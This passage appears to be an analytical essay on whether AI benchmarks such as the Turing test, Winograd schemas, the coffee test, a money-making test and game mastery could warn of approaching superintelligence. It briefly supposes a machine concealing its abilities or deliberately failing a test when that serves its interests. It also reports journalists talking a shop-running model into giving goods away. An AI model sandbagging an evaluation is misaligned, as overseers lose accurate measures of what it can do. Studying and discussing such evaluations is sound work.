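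Dennett would reply that the judge can always ask for something else. For example, a judge could teach the witness an invented game, then change a rule halfway through. Nobody can prepare an answer to that in advance, so a machine that coped well with many such demands would need much of the flexibility that "human-level" implies. This is the best defence of Etzioni's first premise, but it applies only to the unrestricted test with able judges. The five-minute games tested very little of what Dennett had in mind.

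Familiarity with AI is also not enough to make someone a good judge. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither consistently predicted accuracy. Participants had only five minutes, so people chosen for their skill at interrogation might still do much better with more time.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

A system far beyond human ability would have no reason to resemble a person unless someone asked it to. To pass the test, it would have to hide much of what it could do. In the sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, or its accuracy would expose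 it.

Jones and Bergen had to do something similar with speed. Their software held back each message to imitate reading, typing and thinking. For a 40-character reply to a 40-character message, the fixed part of the delay comes to

$$1 + (0.3 \times 40) + (0.03 \times 40) = 14.2 \text{ seconds}$$

and a further random pause stood for thinking time. A language model can write such a reply almost at once. Ignorance helped as well, since the verdicts that interrogators based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. The further a machine is ahead of people, the more of this concealment it needs.

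Block similarly worried that judges who are too good at their job might detect an intelligent machine by some "machinish" style and reject it for that alone. He added that an intelligent machine might choose not to act intelligently, and so could fail the test, if it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests.

Failing the Turing test provides little reassurance that superintelligence is far off. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 passed with one set of instructions and failed with another. If every current system failed a two-hour test, they might be far from human-level, or their developers might have trained them to admit to being AI. Superintelligence might arrive before any system passes such a test, so a pass may come too late to serve as a warning.

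### How long after a pass?

In his article, Etzioni's only support for his second premise, that superintelligence quickly follows human-level AI, is that many computer scientists believe it. The LessWrong reply pointed out that many computer scientists also believed that superintelligence would come within about fifteen years and that AI threatened human existence. Etzioni did not accept those views on the same authority.

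Kurzweil, who made the bet for 2029, expects a longer interval. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He used "the Singularity" to mean a transformation in which the machine intelligence created in one year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. On his dates, a pass would give sixteen years' warning, which is enough time to set up a regulator and revise its rules several times.

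But Kurzweil reached both dates largely by extrapolating the growth of computing power, so the sixteen years between them come from his projection, and nobody has observed such an interval. In the growth model of Chan and colleagues, the interval could be much shorter if AI research speeds itself up, and much longer if it does not. Kurzweil's sixteen years also begin when a machine passes a demanding test, so it would be a mistake to count them from GPT-4.5's five-minute pass in 2025 and call 2041 his forecast.

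Etzioni's conclusion is therefore stronger than his argument supports. Even if only human-level AI can pass a strict test, the lead time before superintelligence might be months or decades. But an unknown lead time is not much use for planning, so he may have been right to leave the test off his list.

### The case that the pass matters

The best case for taking the passes seriously rests on a larger body of evidence, of which they are one part. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. All four work at UC San Diego, like the researchers who ran the Turing tests. Leon Bergen and Benjamin Bergen, who helped run those tests, are different people.

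Johnson, in an article for the university, describes their reasoning. General intelligence, as they define it, needs breadth, or ability in many domains, and depth, or strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task or abilities beyond human ones, because no individual person meets those demands. Nor does it require a humanlike brain, which they regard as only one kind of cognitive architecture. They then set out a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence:

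| Level | What a system must do | Do leading models meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not claimed |

People judge one another's intelligence in much the same way. A conversation followed by some difficult work is usually enough, without examining the brain. Chen argues in the comment that machines should be judged by the same standard, and concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

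The argument addresses a weakness of the Turing test, since a machine that was only good at small talk would fail at expert-level problems. But nearly all the evidence then comes from the expert-level performance. Once someone knows that a system can solve PhD-level problems in several fields, learning that it can also chat for five minutes hardly changes their estimate of its general ability. Passing the Turing test helps the argument mainly by ruling out a system that excels at exams but is useless in conversation.

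In *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to judging machine intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody fully understands how their minds produce it. Engineers built language models to predict the next word, and he thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without supposing that they understand. He would accept that a system has artificial general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

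That standard seems too strict. A computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so no machine could meet the standard. Block takes the more moderate view that only some mechanisms, such as looking up stored conversations, rule out intelligence. Vannacci would need to show that predicting words also rules it out. For a forecast of superintelligence, what a system can do matters more than whether it understands. A system that designed better AI than people can would start the process Good described, even if it understood nothing.

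The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Although the terms sound equivalent, many people use AGI to mean something more demanding than the flexible competence of one ordinary person, such as a system that could do most jobs. A reader can accept the comment's argument about general intelligence without accepting that AGI in this stronger sense has arrived.

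A survey from the previous year appears to support the opposite view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Respondents judged how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was only about scaling them up. A respondent who expected one new idea, added to today's methods, to produce AGI within ten years could still answer "very unlikely".

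It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. The survey's 475 respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the theme on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of about 150 people, who may have been those with the strongest opinions. Their answers also predate the models that the Nature comment assessed.

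Most survey respondents doubted that extending existing methods would produce AGI, while according to the comment, general intelligence at the level of an individual person is already here. Both could be right if the respondents meant something more demanding by AGI. Still, the survey shows that many researchers saw no quick, direct way to get from the systems that were passing Turing tests to AGI, which counts against treating a pass as a sign that superintelligence is close.

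### The five-minute test as a warning sign

An ordinary model with a good prompt can pass a five-minute Turing test before superintelligence arrives, but nobody knows how long before. A pass can also serve as a warning only once. GPT-4.5 passed in early 2025, and a pass by a later model under the same conditions adds almost no information.

False alarms are its main weakness. A pass needs a fluent language model, a persona and interrogators who like small talk, and all of these could exist in a world where superintelligence is fifty years away. Return to the 1,000 possible worlds in which superintelligence is near in 100, and suppose, again only for illustration, that a five-minute pass would have occurred by now in 95% of those and in 80% of the rest. The probability that superintelligence is near becomes

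$$\frac{95}{95+720} \approx 12\%$$

In *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (The Skeptic, 2026), Richard Glover complains that people treat the test as a talisman that will tell them when a language model is about to become Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. A rise of two percentage points from 10% does not justify that much trust in the test.

The test does much better on measurement. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, repeated the experiment on a second group of people and published the transcripts, so other researchers can check a claimed pass. But the experiment that established the pass also showed how anyone can game the test with a page of instructions.

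Passing a five-minute Turing test is better evidence of a more immediate danger, fraud by impersonation, than of approaching superintelligence. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A fraudster needs a machine to do this for only a few minutes.

### A long test by expert judges

A pass in a two-hour interview with skilled, suspicious judges would be much less likely to be a false alarm, for Dennett's reasons. It is hard to see how a persona alone could get a machine through two hours of newly invented problems. If such a pass would occur in 70% of the worlds where superintelligence is near and in 20% of the others, it would raise the estimated probability that superintelligence is near from 10% to 28%, though these figures are also guesses.

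The stricter test probably gives less warning, since a machine that can pass it is likely to come later. After a pass, superintelligence would be very close if Etzioni is right and about sixteen years away if Kurzweil is right. Observers could not tell from the result alone which of them to believe.

Measurement is also harder. Two hours of an expert's time is expensive, "expert" has no agreed definition, and with a panel of three, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, the result depends a good deal on luck. Two committees could choose different judges and get opposite results from the same machine.

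Developers would find this test harder to game, because the judges can change their questions once a trick becomes known. But AI companies have little commercial reason to build a product that can keep up a false life story for two hours, so a system able to pass might never take the test, and the warning would be missed. Researchers can also directly test most of what the judges would be looking for, such as learning an unfamiliar game or keeping track of a long argument, without asking the machine to pretend to be a person.

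## Do the tests proposed to replace the Turing test give better warning?

A machine taking the Turing test has to pretend to be human, which rewards evasion. Several researchers have proposed tests that don't require pretending. Some use short questions with right answers, and others use practical tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a million dollars.

### Winograd schemas

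The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the best-known written test in 2010. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained that programs in the Loebner contest produced jokes, puns and emotional outbursts but rarely answered directly. They wanted questions that programs could not avoid answering in this way, that ordinary English speakers would find easy, and that a computer could mark.

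They named their questions Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The standard example starts from this sentence:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", almost everyone takes "it" to mean the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Because only that word changes, a rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" gives the same answer for both versions and gets one of them wrong. The examiner picks one version of each pair at random, so such a rule scores 50% on average, the same as guessing.

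It seemed that a machine could do better only if it knew that a thing doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small. Levesque and colleagues also rejected pairs that a program could solve by word association. In one rejected pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. The researchers called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that having a vast amount of English text would not help much.

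For a few years they seemed to be right. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe a contest held at an international AI conference in 2016. It offered a $25,000 prize for scoring at least 90% in each of two rounds. The first round had 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published writing, and the second would have used true Winograd schemas. Six programs entered. The best scored 58%, after a correction for faulty punctuation in the input, and none qualified for the second round.

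Language models then solved the schemas within about three years. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2, which had learned to predict text and had no special training on pronouns, scored 70.7% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another model, with additional training on similar problems, had reached 90.1%, compared with about 92% for people. A few months later Etzioni tried a version of the trophy sentence on Alexa to show what AI lacked, but the best systems could already handle most such sentences.

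### What the designers concluded

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that machines had solved the schemas without acquiring reliable common sense. Two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped design the challenge. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this result in an email to Davis in February 2011, warning that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan, the review's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system to score much better than chance.

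Thirty-seven of the 273 sentences were flawed because simple word patterns give the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these shortcuts cannot account for a score of 90%.

Changing the task gives better evidence. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which scores fell sharply once researchers corrected for lenient scoring, unintended patterns in the questions, and answers that had appeared in the training text. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

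*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 schema-like problems that other researchers had built to be harder to exploit. The team reworded 1,267 of the problems (dropping some faulty ones) so that the missing word came at the end of the sentence. All ten models did worse. Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and memorised answers explained little of its score. But the rewording also changed how the researchers calculated the scores, which may account for part of the drop. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result gives little indication of how current ones would do.

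Kocijan and colleagues attribute the failure to the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, because people use common sense to do so. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense, because developers can always assemble matching training data. They suggest longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document or carrying out a new job from verbal instructions, but these are harder to grade. The designers had considered requiring an explanation for each answer, but left this out because they had no clear way to grade one.

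The 90% score, reached in 2019, was close to worthless as a warning of superintelligence, because nobody could tell from it whether superintelligence was five years away or fifty. How the scores rose was probably more informative. A general method, predicting text, had overtaken years of specialised work on a problem that its designers thought text alone could not solve. A commenter on the LessWrong reply to Etzioni drew that lesson from GPT-2's result at the time, calling it an example of how the speed of progress can surprise people.

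### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not entered before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues with turning the prediction into a test of general intelligence in 2012. The robot has to find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, and look for the coffee in the cupboards. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes a version in which the robot must first knock on the door and explain itself to a householder who has no other connection with the experiment.

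No robot appears to have passed Wozniak's test, though companies have got much closer since 2025. In November 2025 Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, showed its wheeled robot Memo making an espresso. Jacobs describes in *The age of household robots might finally be here* how Memo filled the filter with ground coffee, pressed it down, locked it into the machine, placed a cup and started the brew. The demonstration took place in one kitchen, but the hard part of the test is making coffee in a kitchen the robot has never seen before.

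By July 2026 Memo could fold laundry in homes it had never entered, with a 99.1% success rate according to its maker, Sunday. But News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that Memo was still learning to make coffee reliably enough to meet Sunday's own standard. In September Figure, another Californian company, sent its humanoid robot into 30 rented homes to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that in one of the company's comparisons the model succeeded at 56% of whole tasks, while a similar model that had not first learned from data on human behaviour succeeded at 9%. Nobody outside the companies has checked either set of figures.

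A general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has also done kitchen work. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech used it to direct a humanoid robot, which gathered up bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk in a kitchen the robot had not seen. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the team had shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stood still while Astra was processing, and its finger motors overheated with long use.

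How close this is to a pass depends on how reliable the robot has to be. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, quotes a strict version in which the robot must succeed in three unfamiliar places without a mistake. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time would manage that in

$$0.56^3 \approx 18\%$$

of attempts, if the three results are independent. Gunz gives 2034 as the experts' median forecast for a pass, but does not name the survey. Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's*, a small prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of a pass before 2029 at 73%. Its version requires only one house, so the two forecasts may not conflict.

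The coffee test is a poor warning of superintelligence mainly because it could come too late. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations in writing and as controllers of a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always safe and helpful. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate is not typical. But the contrast suggests that an AI's ability with text can far exceed its ability with objects. An AI can do AI research without handling objects, so it could set off an intelligence explosion before any robot passed the coffee test.

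A pass could also be a false alarm. MIRI's post compares the coffee test with driving, which a researcher in the 1960s might have taken as proof of general intelligence. But Google's early driverless cars relied on a precise map of almost every road, made in advance, which such a researcher might not have thought of. Robot companies can similarly train their robots on thousands of kitchens until few are really unfamiliar.

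### A degree and a job

Goertzel proposed a harder test in 2012, the robot college student. A robot would enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. This covers far more than an exam does, because a student has to choose courses, remember material from one term to the next, work with other people and recover from a bad mark.

No university appears to have run the test. The nearest evidence is language models' exam performance, which the 2026 Nature comment relied on to credit them with solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Exams leave out most of what makes a degree a broad test, and developers can train models on published exam papers and answers.

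The time the test takes is a more serious problem for a warning sign. A bachelor's degree usually takes three or four years, and AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a robot enrolled today and graduated on schedule, its degree would show what an obsolete system could do. Letting the robot study faster would shorten the delay, but it would no longer be taking classes the way people do.

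In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. He later relaxed the test so that employers need not actually give machines the jobs, as long as the machines could do them. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's, since making coffee is one small piece of paid work.

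MIRI's post leans towards the employment test as its working definition of AGI and suggests how to run it. Examiners would list economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each, like the written and practical tests for a lorry driver's licence. The post notes that this is somewhat unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams. An AI that passed them all would already have a broader range of skills than any individual human, so a full pass would be a very late warning sign.

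Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. Partial results would be more useful than a single pass, because observers could watch the fraction rise from 10% to 20%. Nobody seems to have run this test across a representative list of whole jobs, and setting fair exams for hundreds of occupations would be a large undertaking.

The fraction can also mislead because some jobs matter much more than others to an intelligence explosion. If AI research were one of 100 jobs on the list, a system that could do only that job would score 1%, even though it could start the process Good described. A system that could do the other 99 jobs would score 99% and might transform the economy without improving itself.

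### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test in which an AI would receive $100,000 and have a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. He restated the test in January 2026 as turning $100,000 legally into $1 million. To do this through trade, the AI would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the marketing, with people involved only where the law or a bank requires it. Suleyman meant the test to identify a stage between today's narrow systems and AGI, so it is at least intended to give some lead time.

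Public experiments have been on a much smaller scale. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The model lost money, partly by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked and by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase later that year, newer Claude models with better tools mostly avoided loss-making weeks. But when Wall Street Journal journalists tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded the model running it to give goods away, and the venture ended more than $1,000 in the red.

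Andon Labs also built a simulated vending business in which a model starts with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, more than the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing and ended with less than $500, so an opinion of the model based on a single run would depend heavily on which run it was.

Luck matters even more in Suleyman's test, because gambling is legal in many places. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten, so a program that simply placed the whole $100,000 on such a bet would pass 10% of the time. If a developer ran ten of these programs, the probability of at least one success would be

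$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The developer could then announce the winner and keep quiet about the other nine. A fair trial would need many attempts, registered in advance, and few organisations would pay $100,000 for each one.

Human help also makes a success harder to interpret. Andon Labs' staff restocked the office shop by hand, and a person has to open the bank account for any AI business. These contributions are small, but most of the profit could come from a supplier that a person recommended, or from customers who buy because a famous AI runs the shop. The same question arose in the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed only when given a page of human advice on the persona to adopt.

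Competition would also affect the result. An opportunity to multiply money by ten within months does not last once many capable agents are looking for it. If several companies released equally capable systems at once, each might do worse on the test than a single system would have done the year before, even though AI as a whole had improved.

### Four tests at once

Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, each define general AI by a set of four tests. A single system must pass all four and be integrated enough to explain its own answers.

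| "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a broad exam of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Match the 75th percentile of students in the SAT maths exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
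| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

Combining tests reduces false alarms, because a trick that works on one rarely works on the others. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a system had already scored over 91% on WinoGrande by 2021, despite little progress in common sense. On its own that would have met the schema requirement, but the same system could not have explored a video game. Suppose that each of four tests has a 30% chance of being passed in a world where superintelligence is far away. If the passes are independent, the chance of all four is

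$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$$

The real reduction is smaller. Larger models trained on more data tend to get better at conversation, maths and programming together, so passing one of these tests makes passing the others more likely. If a model that passed one of the four always passed the other three, combining them would leave the figure at 30%. Combining tests of very different abilities therefore lowers the figure most, and the model car test is the most different of the eight.

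The car also shows that a combined test gives no warning until AI passes the last of its parts. Robots still struggle with finger motors and unfamiliar cupboards. If AI took over AI research before a robot could build the car, the second question would remain unresolved throughout the period when a warning was most useful. The limit on SAT exams in the first question could delay that question's resolution for an even less relevant reason. A language model's training data probably includes more than ten past papers, so a model might easily do the maths and still not qualify.

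### How the tests compare

The practical and composite tests would give fewer false alarms than a five-minute Turing test, since a system cannot make coffee or finish a degree just by adopting a persona. But they would mostly give less lead time. The broader a test is, the closer a system must be to human level to pass it, and if Etzioni and Bostrom are right about how quickly superintelligence would follow, the warning would be short. The lead times in the table are rough judgements because nobody has observed the arrival of superintelligence.

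| Test | What it demands | Status in October 2026 | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Choosing what a pronoun refers to | Passed at near-human level in 2019 | At least seven years, too long to signal that superintelligence is near |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | No known pass; robots do other chores in unfamiliar homes | Possibly none, if robots lag behind software |
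| Robot student | Earning a degree as people do | No known attempt | Short, because the degree itself takes years |
| Employment test | Doing most important human jobs | No known full trial | Short for a full pass; longer for a rising fraction of jobs |
| Suleyman's test | Legally turning $100,000 into $1 million | Small shops and simulations, with mixed results | Unknown, perhaps some years |
| Weakly general AI | Four tests of language, maths and play by one system | Schema part met separately by 2021 | Perhaps some years, less if the training-data limit delays it |
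| First general AI system | Four harder tests, including assembly by a robot | Robotic assembly likely to be the slowest part | Short or none |

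## Does mastering a game or one hard task show general ability?

Before anyone had built a strong chess program, many researchers expected that building one would require general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrongly predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

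If they had been right, a win over the world champion would have been an excellent warning sign, because anyone could observe it and nobody could easily fake it.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It chose its moves by search:

1. It went through its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth.
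2. It scored the positions at the end of these lines with an evaluation function, a formula that added up features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king.
3. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would always choose the move that was best for itself.
4. It played the move that came out highest.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let the program skip most of the work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of +1, and then finds that the opponent has a reply to a second move that leaves the program at −3. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first.

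The engineers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give an average speed of 200 million positions per second, from 480 special chess chips. In three minutes that comes to 36 billion positions. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a search of every line would reach a depth of

$$\frac{\log(3.6 \times 10^{10})}{\log 35} \approx 6.8$$

single moves. Alpha-beta pruning can at best double that depth.

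People supplied Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Its engineers set out to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, along with terms to cover the known weaknesses of computers. But the program could use this knowledge only to score positions. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer a simple question such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

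Davis, writing after Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue in 1996, thought Hofstadter had been right at a deeper level. Unlike Deep Blue, Kasparov could step back from the game, work out where his opponent was weak and exploit it. Davis added that this ability would remain important even if a later machine won, as one did in 1997.

Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter noticed that people use general abilities to play chess and inferred that a machine would need them too, but Deep Blue won without them. The inference is tempting, and Davis later helped design the Winograd challenge, which relied on a similar assumption about interpreting pronouns.

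### What AlphaGo and its successors removed

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. A typical position has roughly 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good evaluation function because the value of a stone depends on the whole board. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted by training. One network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and AlphaGo used both to search ahead. The networks learned first from the games of strong human players and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

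AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) did without the human games. A single network started from random play and improved as follows:

1. In each position the network gives every move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and predicts the final result, $v$.
2. A search uses these to look ahead and produces its own move probabilities, $\pi(a)$, which are usually better.
3. The program plays a move chosen from $\pi$ and carries on to the end of the game, where the result $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
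4. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as its initial move choices get closer to those the search found by looking ahead. The next round of games then uses the stronger network, so the search finds still better moves.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied the same procedure to chess, shogi and Go. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) credits it with surpassing the strongest chess engines that relied on hand-written evaluation. MuZero (2019) did not need the rules to look ahead. It learned one function that turned its observations into an internal state, a second that predicted the next state and any reward after a given move, and a third that suggested moves and predicted results. It searched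 entirely within this learned model.

| System | Human input it no longer needed | What it played |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | A hand-written evaluation function | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Records of human games | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Shortcuts that hold only for Go, such as treating a rotated board as equivalent | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

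The last column makes the later systems look more versatile than they were. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. The training method had become general, but each trained system was still as narrow as Deep Blue. The method also needed far more practice than a person does. MuZero's original version used about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play.

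### Etzioni on who deserves the credit

Etzioni left victories in games off his list of warning signs. He thought most of the "so-called artificial intelligence" in them was human work, because people frame the problem and design the solution, and the machine only runs their algorithm. He therefore credited AlphaGo's win to the team at DeepMind. He thought this explained why it takes years to extend a success from one narrow task to another, and noted that AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

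He was right about how much the framing contributes. A game of Go ends with a clear winner, has a short list of legal moves, and can run on a computer millions of times at almost no cost. Someone building a machine to run a hospital ward would have none of these advantages.

But who deserves credit for a system is a poor guide to what will happen next. People design every AI system, so by this reasoning even a machine that cured cancer unaided would show only that its designers were talented. A forecaster needs to know how much new human work each further task takes. DeepMind had been reducing that amount for four years. Etzioni's remark about scope was true of AlphaZero but not of its successor, MuZero, which appeared three months before his article.

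Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who replied to Etzioni on LessWrong, agreed that progress in games was far from conclusive evidence that human-level AI was near. But he disputed the claim that human scientists spoon-feed AI everything it learns. OpenAI had given GPT-2 an enormous amount of text from the internet and very little other guidance, and Kokotajlo remarked that he had been spoon-fed much more in his own education. In 2020, language models had no victory as famous as AlphaGo's, but they were a more worrying development if the test is how much of the work humans do.

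### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected gains to come from many firms across the economy, each contributing specialised components and hard-won knowledge of its own field.

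Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program became superhuman after three days of playing itself. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than the version that had studied that knowledge. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. DeepMind also didn't need a market of suppliers, since the new program was simpler than the old one. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being no match for professionals to being far better than them, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but said that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

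Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could improve quickly at particular tasks. The dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of human-level AI. One more tool was therefore very little evidence for either side. He thought progress averaged over all domains had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries.

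Hanson had the better argument about AlphaGo Zero itself. A Go program can lose a million games overnight and learn from each of them, whereas a company cannot launch a million products to find out which ones fail. AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play indicate how fast a machine can improve when it can practice almost without limit and gets perfect feedback.

Hanson's reply could be used to dismiss almost any narrow success, since each could be one more tool. Later systems that became much broader without becoming much more complicated would be evidence against him, and language models are the obvious candidates. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo wrote that much of it applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power to beat all sorts of specialised programs without extra training for each task. That is better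 evidence against Hanson than AlphaGo Zero was, because one trained model did all those tasks. Yudkowsky's picture has not fully come true either, since several companies have built language models of broadly similar ability and none is far ahead of the others.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. A specialised system and general language models reached medal standard one year apart, so their results are close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of system.

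In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It resembled AlphaZero, except that its feedback was whether Lean accepted a proof instead of whether it won a game. When a problem asked for an unknown value, AlphaProof generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples and tried to prove the rest. The two programs solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. They took 19 seconds to solve the geometry problem and up to three days for some of the others, while students get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

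The results were uneven in a way that a human medallist's rarely are. AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants managed to solve, but it could not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

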